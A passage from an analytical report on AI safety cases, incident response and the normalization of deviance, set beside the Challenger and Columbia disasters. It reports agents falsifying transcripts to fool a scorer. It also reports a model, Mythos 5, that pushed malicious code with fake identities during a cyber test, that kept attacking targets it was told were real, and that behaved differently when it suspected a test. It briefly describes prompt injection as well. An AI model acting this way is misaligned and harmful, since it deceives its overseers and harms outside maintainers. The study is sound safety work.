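- **Testing agents one at a time shows what they can do.** Together, the agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. If each of M's 300 attempts used a single copy, the failures say little about what many copies could do together.
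- **Transcripts are accurate records.** Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The falsification they saw was small in scale, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but a reviewer can no longer take a log at face value.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Their remit did not cover earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's planned fixes, so their findings cannot show that the problem is solved. The findings also do not establish how often agents with solvable tasks would have started something similar, since agents usually looked for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible.

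### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. The other was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

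The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had not thought that models with alignment training clearly needed to be told to leave outsiders alone. Both assumptions were reasonable at one time, but neither was tied to an event that would force someone to recheck it.

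In the earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four other models. The incident does not refute that finding, which concerned different models and different behaviour, but it does show that such a result is weak evidence about the next model in a different setting.

The institute's response times can also be compared with the seven-day timetable. The activity began on July 25 and general security monitoring raised the alarm on July 28, so detection may have taken three days. Staff then stopped every run within an hour, but shutting down a test is much easier than withdrawing a product because no customers depend on a test. The institute published its first account a week after the alarm and its alignment investigation after twelve weeks.

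In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the scenario in simulation to investigate whether Mythos 5 had believed its targets were real. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

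These results weaken but do not eliminate the explanation that the model thought it was in a game. The people in the reruns were simulated, and the model may not have believed what it was told. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is the right default for a safety case, because otherwise a model could invalidate evidence against it by writing that the situation was not real.

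Newer Claude models attacked less often in the reruns but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If training explains it, the newer models should also behave better in the field, but if awareness does, they may behave as badly as Mythos 5 once they think nobody is testing them. Comparing only the runs in which a model does not mention a test would help, though a model can suspect a test without saying so. Until someone determines how much each explanation contributes, a developer should not cite the lower attack rate as proof that it has fixed the problem.

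### Abilities that tests missed

There seems to be no clearly documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which use after a public release revealed a dangerous capability that the developer's tests had missed. The closest case involves Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a new 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic carried out before wider internal use. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Unlike M's case, this one concerned what the model tended to do rather than what it could do, and the model was used only inside the company.

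The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that tests rarely miss anything. People who misuse models do not publish their successes, and a company that confirms a report has little commercial reason to publish it. Developers have also begun to treat some leading models as dangerous when they cannot rule out the danger, so there are fewer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability for field reports to contradict.

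### Handling the report about M

M's developer can use the seven-day timetable for the customer's report if it treats each deadline as the longest it may wait before acting. The danger is a known task and the customer has already detected it, so the timetable starts when the report arrives.

1. **Intake, within hours.** The developer saves the session log, the server's record of which model answered, and the customer's prompts and tools. It enters the report in the safety case that day, even if the staff who receive it are sceptical, because people easily explain such reports away.
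2. **Interim status, on the first day.** Both legs and the top claim become unsupported. The developer tells the board which claims have changed and that nobody has yet confirmed or refuted the report.
3. **Restrictions, also on the first day.** The developer suspends the relaxed safeguards for all vetted security companies and admits no new customers. If it cannot justify keeping M available with both legs unsupported, it suspends access altogether.
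4. **Reproduction, starting as soon as the test environment is safe.** People who did not work on leg A first repeat the session exactly, then remove the customer's hints, then try related tasks. They plan for about 150 repetitions, in case M succeeds only rarely.
5. **A written revision, by the fifth day.** The developer records what it has tried, what it found and when it will next decide about access. If the result is still unclear, leg A stays unsupported. If M has repeated the task unaided, the developer enters that as counter-evidence and marks leg A as false.

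Reproducing the session is risky because it is another cyber test with relaxed safeguards. After its incident, UK AISI began adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. M's developer needs all of these before it repeats the session. It should also keep the session logs where M cannot alter them.

Meanwhile, other staff should search past sessions for similar successes and read a sample of the transcripts that ordinary monitoring did not flag, since Anthropic missed an incident by searching too narrow a set. If they find earlier successes, the developer must find out why its indicators gave no warning and correct them before relying on them again.

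## How repeated anomalies come to be treated as normal

Suppose M's developer finds the customer's session log inconclusive and accepts the small remaining doubt. Two months later another customer sends a similar report. The staff remember that the first report led to no finding, so they spend two days on the second instead of two weeks, and only an afternoon on a third. Nobody has broken a rule, but the kind of report that once led the developer to restrict access is now treated as routine.

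People gradually accept anomalies as normal because earlier ones did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She developed the idea in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

### The O-rings on Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets to keep hot gas in. Engineers had found heat damage on the O-rings after several earlier flights. The night before Challenger's final launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather would make the seals less reliable. Their managers overruled them, and a seal failed.

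Vaughan expected to find that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules. But in the National Archives, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how an organisation can follow its rules into a disaster:

1. Engineers find an anomaly, analyse it and judge it acceptable, often after a repair. For the O-rings, they added heat-resistant putty.
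2. The next flight returns safely, which makes the decision look right even to people who had doubts.
3. The decision becomes a precedent, and engineers start from it when they judge the next anomaly.
4. Colleagues now know who made the decision, so reversing it is harder. Newcomers who object learn that "this is the way we do it here".

The pattern of information made it hard for engineers to notice that they were gradually coming to treat damage as normal. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

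The mixed signals were poor evidence of whether a repair had worked. Seven of the 23 earlier flights with usable data had heat damage to these seals. If damage struck at random at that rate, a repair that did nothing would still be followed by a clean flight about 70% of the time. Engineers would have needed nine clean flights in a row before the chance of such a run with a useless repair fell below 5%.

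The shuttle's 24 flights without losing a vehicle were not strong evidence either. That many successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, by the same arithmetic used for M's 300 failures.

NASA's Flight Readiness Review was formal, adversarial and open to everyone, but it did not stop the O-ring anomalies from being treated as normal. Senior reviewers relied on the project teams' analysis, and each approval became part of the basis for the next. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy": everyone knew about the O-ring problem, but the organisation's structure obscured how serious it was. M's board would be in the same position if it saw only a line reading "similar report, previously reviewed and accepted".

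### The flights missing from the chart

The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers and managers discussed a chart of O-ring damage against temperature. It showed only the seven flights with damage. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had the most damaged O-rings, but the warmest, at 75°F, had two. The points formed a rough U shape, and the group concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

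Cherry, in *Challenger*, reproduces this chart beside one that includes the 16 undamaged flights, which the group had left out because they seemed uninformative. All 16 had launched at 66°F or above:

| Temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| Above 65°F | 3 | 16 |

If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about 0.4% of the time. The 65°F cut-off comes from the data, so this figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss.

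The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) fitted a model to all 23 flights. They estimated at least a 13% probability of catastrophic joint failure at the forecast temperature of 31°F, against about 2% at 60°F. The 13% estimate is less certain than it looks because the model had to extrapolate to a temperature 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch. Columbia Magazine gives the actual temperature at liftoff as 36°F, which is still far colder than any earlier launch. But NASA would have had good reason to wait even if the true probability had been half the 13% estimate.

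M's developer could make the same mistake by studying only the sessions in which M came close to the dangerous task. If half of those sessions involved a particular tool, the developer could conclude little from that without knowing how often customers use the tool in other sessions.

### Columbia and Nimrod

In 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. Insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing, and the damaged wing failed during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come loose on most missions and that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight. Managers had come to believe that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle.

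NASA's classification of an earlier strike helped sustain this belief. Foam had come off the same part of the tank, the bipod ramp, and managers ordered engineers to look at a redesign. But Spaceflight Now reports that the managers did not declare an "in-flight anomaly", which would have restricted further flights. They treated the foam as a maintenance issue, because repairing tiles could delay the next mission. In safety-case terms, they recorded the foam loss as a defeater for the launch schedule but not for the claim that the shuttle was safe to fly.

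NASA did not know enough about foam loss to justify treating it as normal. The board's findings, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, list seven known cases of foam loss from the left bipod ramp, including some that NASA had not been aware of. The board also found that NASA did not fully understand why foam came off. Engineers therefore had no sound basis for predicting how large the next piece would be or where it would hit.

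The Nimrod review found similar reasoning in a written safety case. The aircraft had been flying for about thirty years, so the people preparing the case assumed it was safe and treated the work as paperwork. A case written on that assumption is unlikely to uncover a hazard that has not yet caused an accident, although finding such hazards is the purpose of a safety case. M's developer would make the same mistake if it rebuilt leg A on the absence of reported attacks since the release.

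### Experiments on near misses

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by luck did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager significantly differently after a failure, but about as well after a near miss as after a success, so an organisation that rates its managers this way rewards them for luck.

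In further studies, participants who knew about earlier near misses more often chose a riskier option over a safer one. Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Their choices therefore seem to reflect a change in feeling more than learning from experience, although a near miss without harm can be evidence that harm is rare.

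Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people underestimate a danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. In a related experiment about hurricanes, people who heard about a near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing. This drop did not occur among people who also heard vivid negative details.

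The participants judged short scenarios individually, and a review team with weeks to study the data might do better. But the participants included NASA staff, so the results are harder to dismiss as a beginner's mistake, and the shuttle programme came to treat repeated anomalies as normal even though it had review teams.

### When a harmless anomaly is good news

Engineers have to learn from experience, and some anomalies are harmless. But treating an anomaly as harmless because no harm followed is sound learning, rather than drift, only if an unsafe system would probably have caused harm.

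Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is unsafe, and that a certain anomaly is three times as likely to appear if it is. Let q be the chance that the anomaly causes harm in an unsafe system, and assume that it never does in a safe one. If the anomaly appears and does no harm, the likelihood ratio for "unsafe" against "safe" is

3 × (1 − q)

| Chance of harm if the system is unsafe (q) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is unsafe |
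|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.85 | 42% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 67% | 1 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 7% |

In this example, a harmless anomaly is reassuring only if such an anomaly would have caused harm more than two-thirds of the time in an unsafe system. Otherwise, it should reduce confidence that the system is safe, because the fact that the anomaly occurred is stronger evidence than the fact that it did no harm.

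Repeated harmless anomalies can eventually bring the probability that the system is unsafe back down. Suppose q is 5% and further appearances of the same anomaly raise no additional suspicion. About 20 more harmless appearances would then return the estimate to the original 20%. This assumes that conditions stay the same, which they did not when Challenger launched on a cold morning.

For M, q is tiny because most customers are not attackers. Even if M could do the task and its safeguards were inadequate, a customer who discovered this would hardly ever cause visible harm. Months without an attack are therefore almost no evidence that the reports were mistaken.

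The three reports from the start of this section illustrate the harm drift does. Suppose that, even after an inconclusive investigation, each report is weak evidence that M is capable, being three times as likely to have arrived if M is capable as if it is not. The 300 failures had left a 2.5% chance that M is capable.

| Inconclusive weak reports | Estimate if the developer adds them up | Estimate if it starts afresh each time |
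|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 19% | 7% |
| 3 | 41% | 7% |

Together, the three reports count for almost as much as the strong report in the earlier calculations. A developer that sets each one aside and returns to the old 2.5% will miss their combined weight. The reports can be added up only if they are independent. If all three customers had followed the same misleading online guide, their reports would count for little more than one.

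Sound learning also needs an explanation that could turn out to be wrong. If the developer accepts a report because "the customer supplied the decisive step", it should expect M to fail whenever nobody supplies that step, and it can test that prediction. If its only reason is "we have seen this before", the developer can predict only that similar reports will keep coming.

### Does the pattern fit AI?

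In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay from Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let AI agents take consequential actions without human checks because "it worked last time". His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. He also lists agents that have formatted hard drives or wiped a production database in ordinary use. He notes that vendors sell agents that act on AI output even though they warn users that AI can make mistakes.

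The argument is strongest for attacks, because a thousand successful tasks are no evidence that an agent would resist an attack if nobody has tried one. For ordinary mistakes, relaxing the checks can be reasonable, because a thousand tasks without an error do suggest that errors are rare, provided someone would have noticed them. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post about the essay, Willison (2025) wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes a headline-grabbing financial loss. If nobody does, the industry will get its evidence from a serious failure, as NASA did.

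Rehberger uses the term more loosely than Vaughan, who traced particular anomalies through years of documented decisions. He describes a general decline in caution but does not measure it.

Some events of 2026 come closer to her pattern. Until the July incident with Claude Mythos 5, the UK's AI Security Institute relied on a judgement it had made for earlier models, that open internet access was an acceptable risk. That judgement had become the baseline, though the institute's account doesn't show anyone there explaining away a string of anomalies. Models' awareness of being tested may be another example. In Anthropic's audits, this awareness shaped choices more often in Claude Mythos 5.2 than in three earlier models. If reviewers compare each model only with the previous one, modest increases could add up until the tests are nearly useless, without any single increase causing alarm.

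Developers have also held models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic did when it paused new releases. These decisions show that developers do not always give in to commercial pressure, but they are limited evidence about normalization. According to Vaughan, NASA also always stopped flying for problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying with ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. An AI developer's response to an ambiguous result that has turned up in its last four models is a better test.

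Outsiders usually can't apply that test. Vaughan could reconstruct NASA's reasoning because investigators had put the records in a public archive. AI companies publish some results for each model, but they rarely publish the internal discussions in which staff decided that a result was tolerable.

### Hindsight, and the cost of stopping

Critics can fairly object that every disaster looks predictable afterwards. Investigators search the history of whatever failed and nearly always find warnings, while nobody catalogues the similar warnings that led nowhere. This is the reverse of the error in the Challenger chart, which left out the flights without damage. Vaughan concedes part of the point, noting that the loss of Columbia draws attention away from any accidents that NASA's reforms after Challenger may have prevented.

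The hindsight objection is weaker for the O-rings than for most examples, because the data NASA had before the launch contained the relation between temperature and O-ring damage. It is stronger for the foam. Every shuttle mission had anomalies in many parts, and a reviewer in 2002 would have had to pick out the foam from all the rest. Still, the reviewer could have seen, without knowing the outcome, that NASA kept accepting damage whose cause it did not fully understand.

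Another objection is that investigating every anomaly is impractical. Surfing Complexity's *You're missing your near misses* (2025), a post about software failures, points out that a company has many more near misses than serious incidents and cannot investigate them all as thoroughly as it does the incidents. It also cannot rank near misses by the damage they did, since they did none. Stopping for every one would be ruinous, and staff who see many false alarms soon stop reacting to them.

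Companies therefore need some way to choose, and US airlines seem to go by experience. 50SkyShades' *US airlines learning from accident close calls* reports on a study of data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from near misses in categories already known to have caused accidents, and may have wasted the information in others. This approach would work poorly for frontier AI, because most of the feared accidents have not happened yet.

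A safety case offers a better filter for deciding which anomalies to investigate. An anomaly that contradicts a stated claim needs an investigation even if it did no harm, while one that contradicts nothing can usually wait. If M occasionally formats a table badly, no claim in its safety case is affected, but if it completes half of the dangerous task, leg A is in question. This filter can miss dangers that the case left out, so somebody should also sample the anomalies it screens out.

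### Countermeasures

Telling people that safety matters appears to help them notice near misses. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* found, in a database of anomaly reports from uncrewed NASA missions, that near-miss reporting was higher when the organisation's climate emphasised safety and when the project's stakes were higher. Laboratory experiments supported both effects. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, found across three studies that messages that safety matters led students and NASA staff to judge near misses more critically. Both results concern recognition, which may not change the decision, since NASA recognised the O-ring damage and flew anyway.

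Independent reviewers might question anomalies that a project has come to treat as normal. The commission that investigated the loss of Challenger told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and local safety staff still depended on money from the activities they oversaw. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia reported in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do the analysis. NASA's history shows that creating a safety office is not enough, though one agency's experience cannot prove that real independence would have saved Columbia.

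NASA then set up a centre to re-examine recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless. Vaughan doubted that it would have the power to reverse long-established judgements. The idea is still worth copying because it makes someone look at the whole series of anomalies instead of only the latest one. M's developer could give that job to people who did not work on the original reports.

A more direct way to address the drift is to decide in advance what result would require withdrawing a claim. At the Challenger teleconference, the engineers recommended waiting until the temperature rose above 53°F, the coldest at which a shuttle had flown. But they proposed this limit hours before the launch, to people who wanted to go ahead, and Morton Thiokol finally described the temperature data as inconclusive. Dalal and colleagues say the key question was what would have counted as proof that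 it was unsafe to launch. If NASA had answered it months earlier, the engineers would only have had to check the temperature against an agreed limit. This single accident is much weaker support than a comparison of organisations with and without such limits would be.

M's developer could write down rules like these before the next report arrives, with its own numbers:

- **Withdrawal:** The developer withdraws leg A if M completes the task once without help, or if all unresolved reports together put the chance that M is capable above 15%. Two weak reports would be enough.
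- **Expiry:** Every accepted doubt lapses after 90 days or when M changes, whichever comes first. Renewing it requires a fresh argument from the original evidence, and an earlier acceptance does not count as evidence.
- **Prediction:** Whoever accepts an anomaly as harmless states what should happen next if that is right. If something else happens, the doubt reopens.
- **Changes:** Nobody may loosen a rule while a report that might trigger it is open.

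The last rule matters because companies change their limits. In 2026, Anthropic twice changed its definition of dramatic acceleration as its models approached the threshold. Such a change may well be an improvement, but outsiders will find that easier to believe if the company makes it when no decision depends on it.

Fixed rules also create an incentive to keep reports out of the record. If a second weak report automatically withdraws leg A, a manager with a sales target has a reason to classify that report as a support ticket instead. So someone who isn't responsible for M's revenue should decide what counts as a report.
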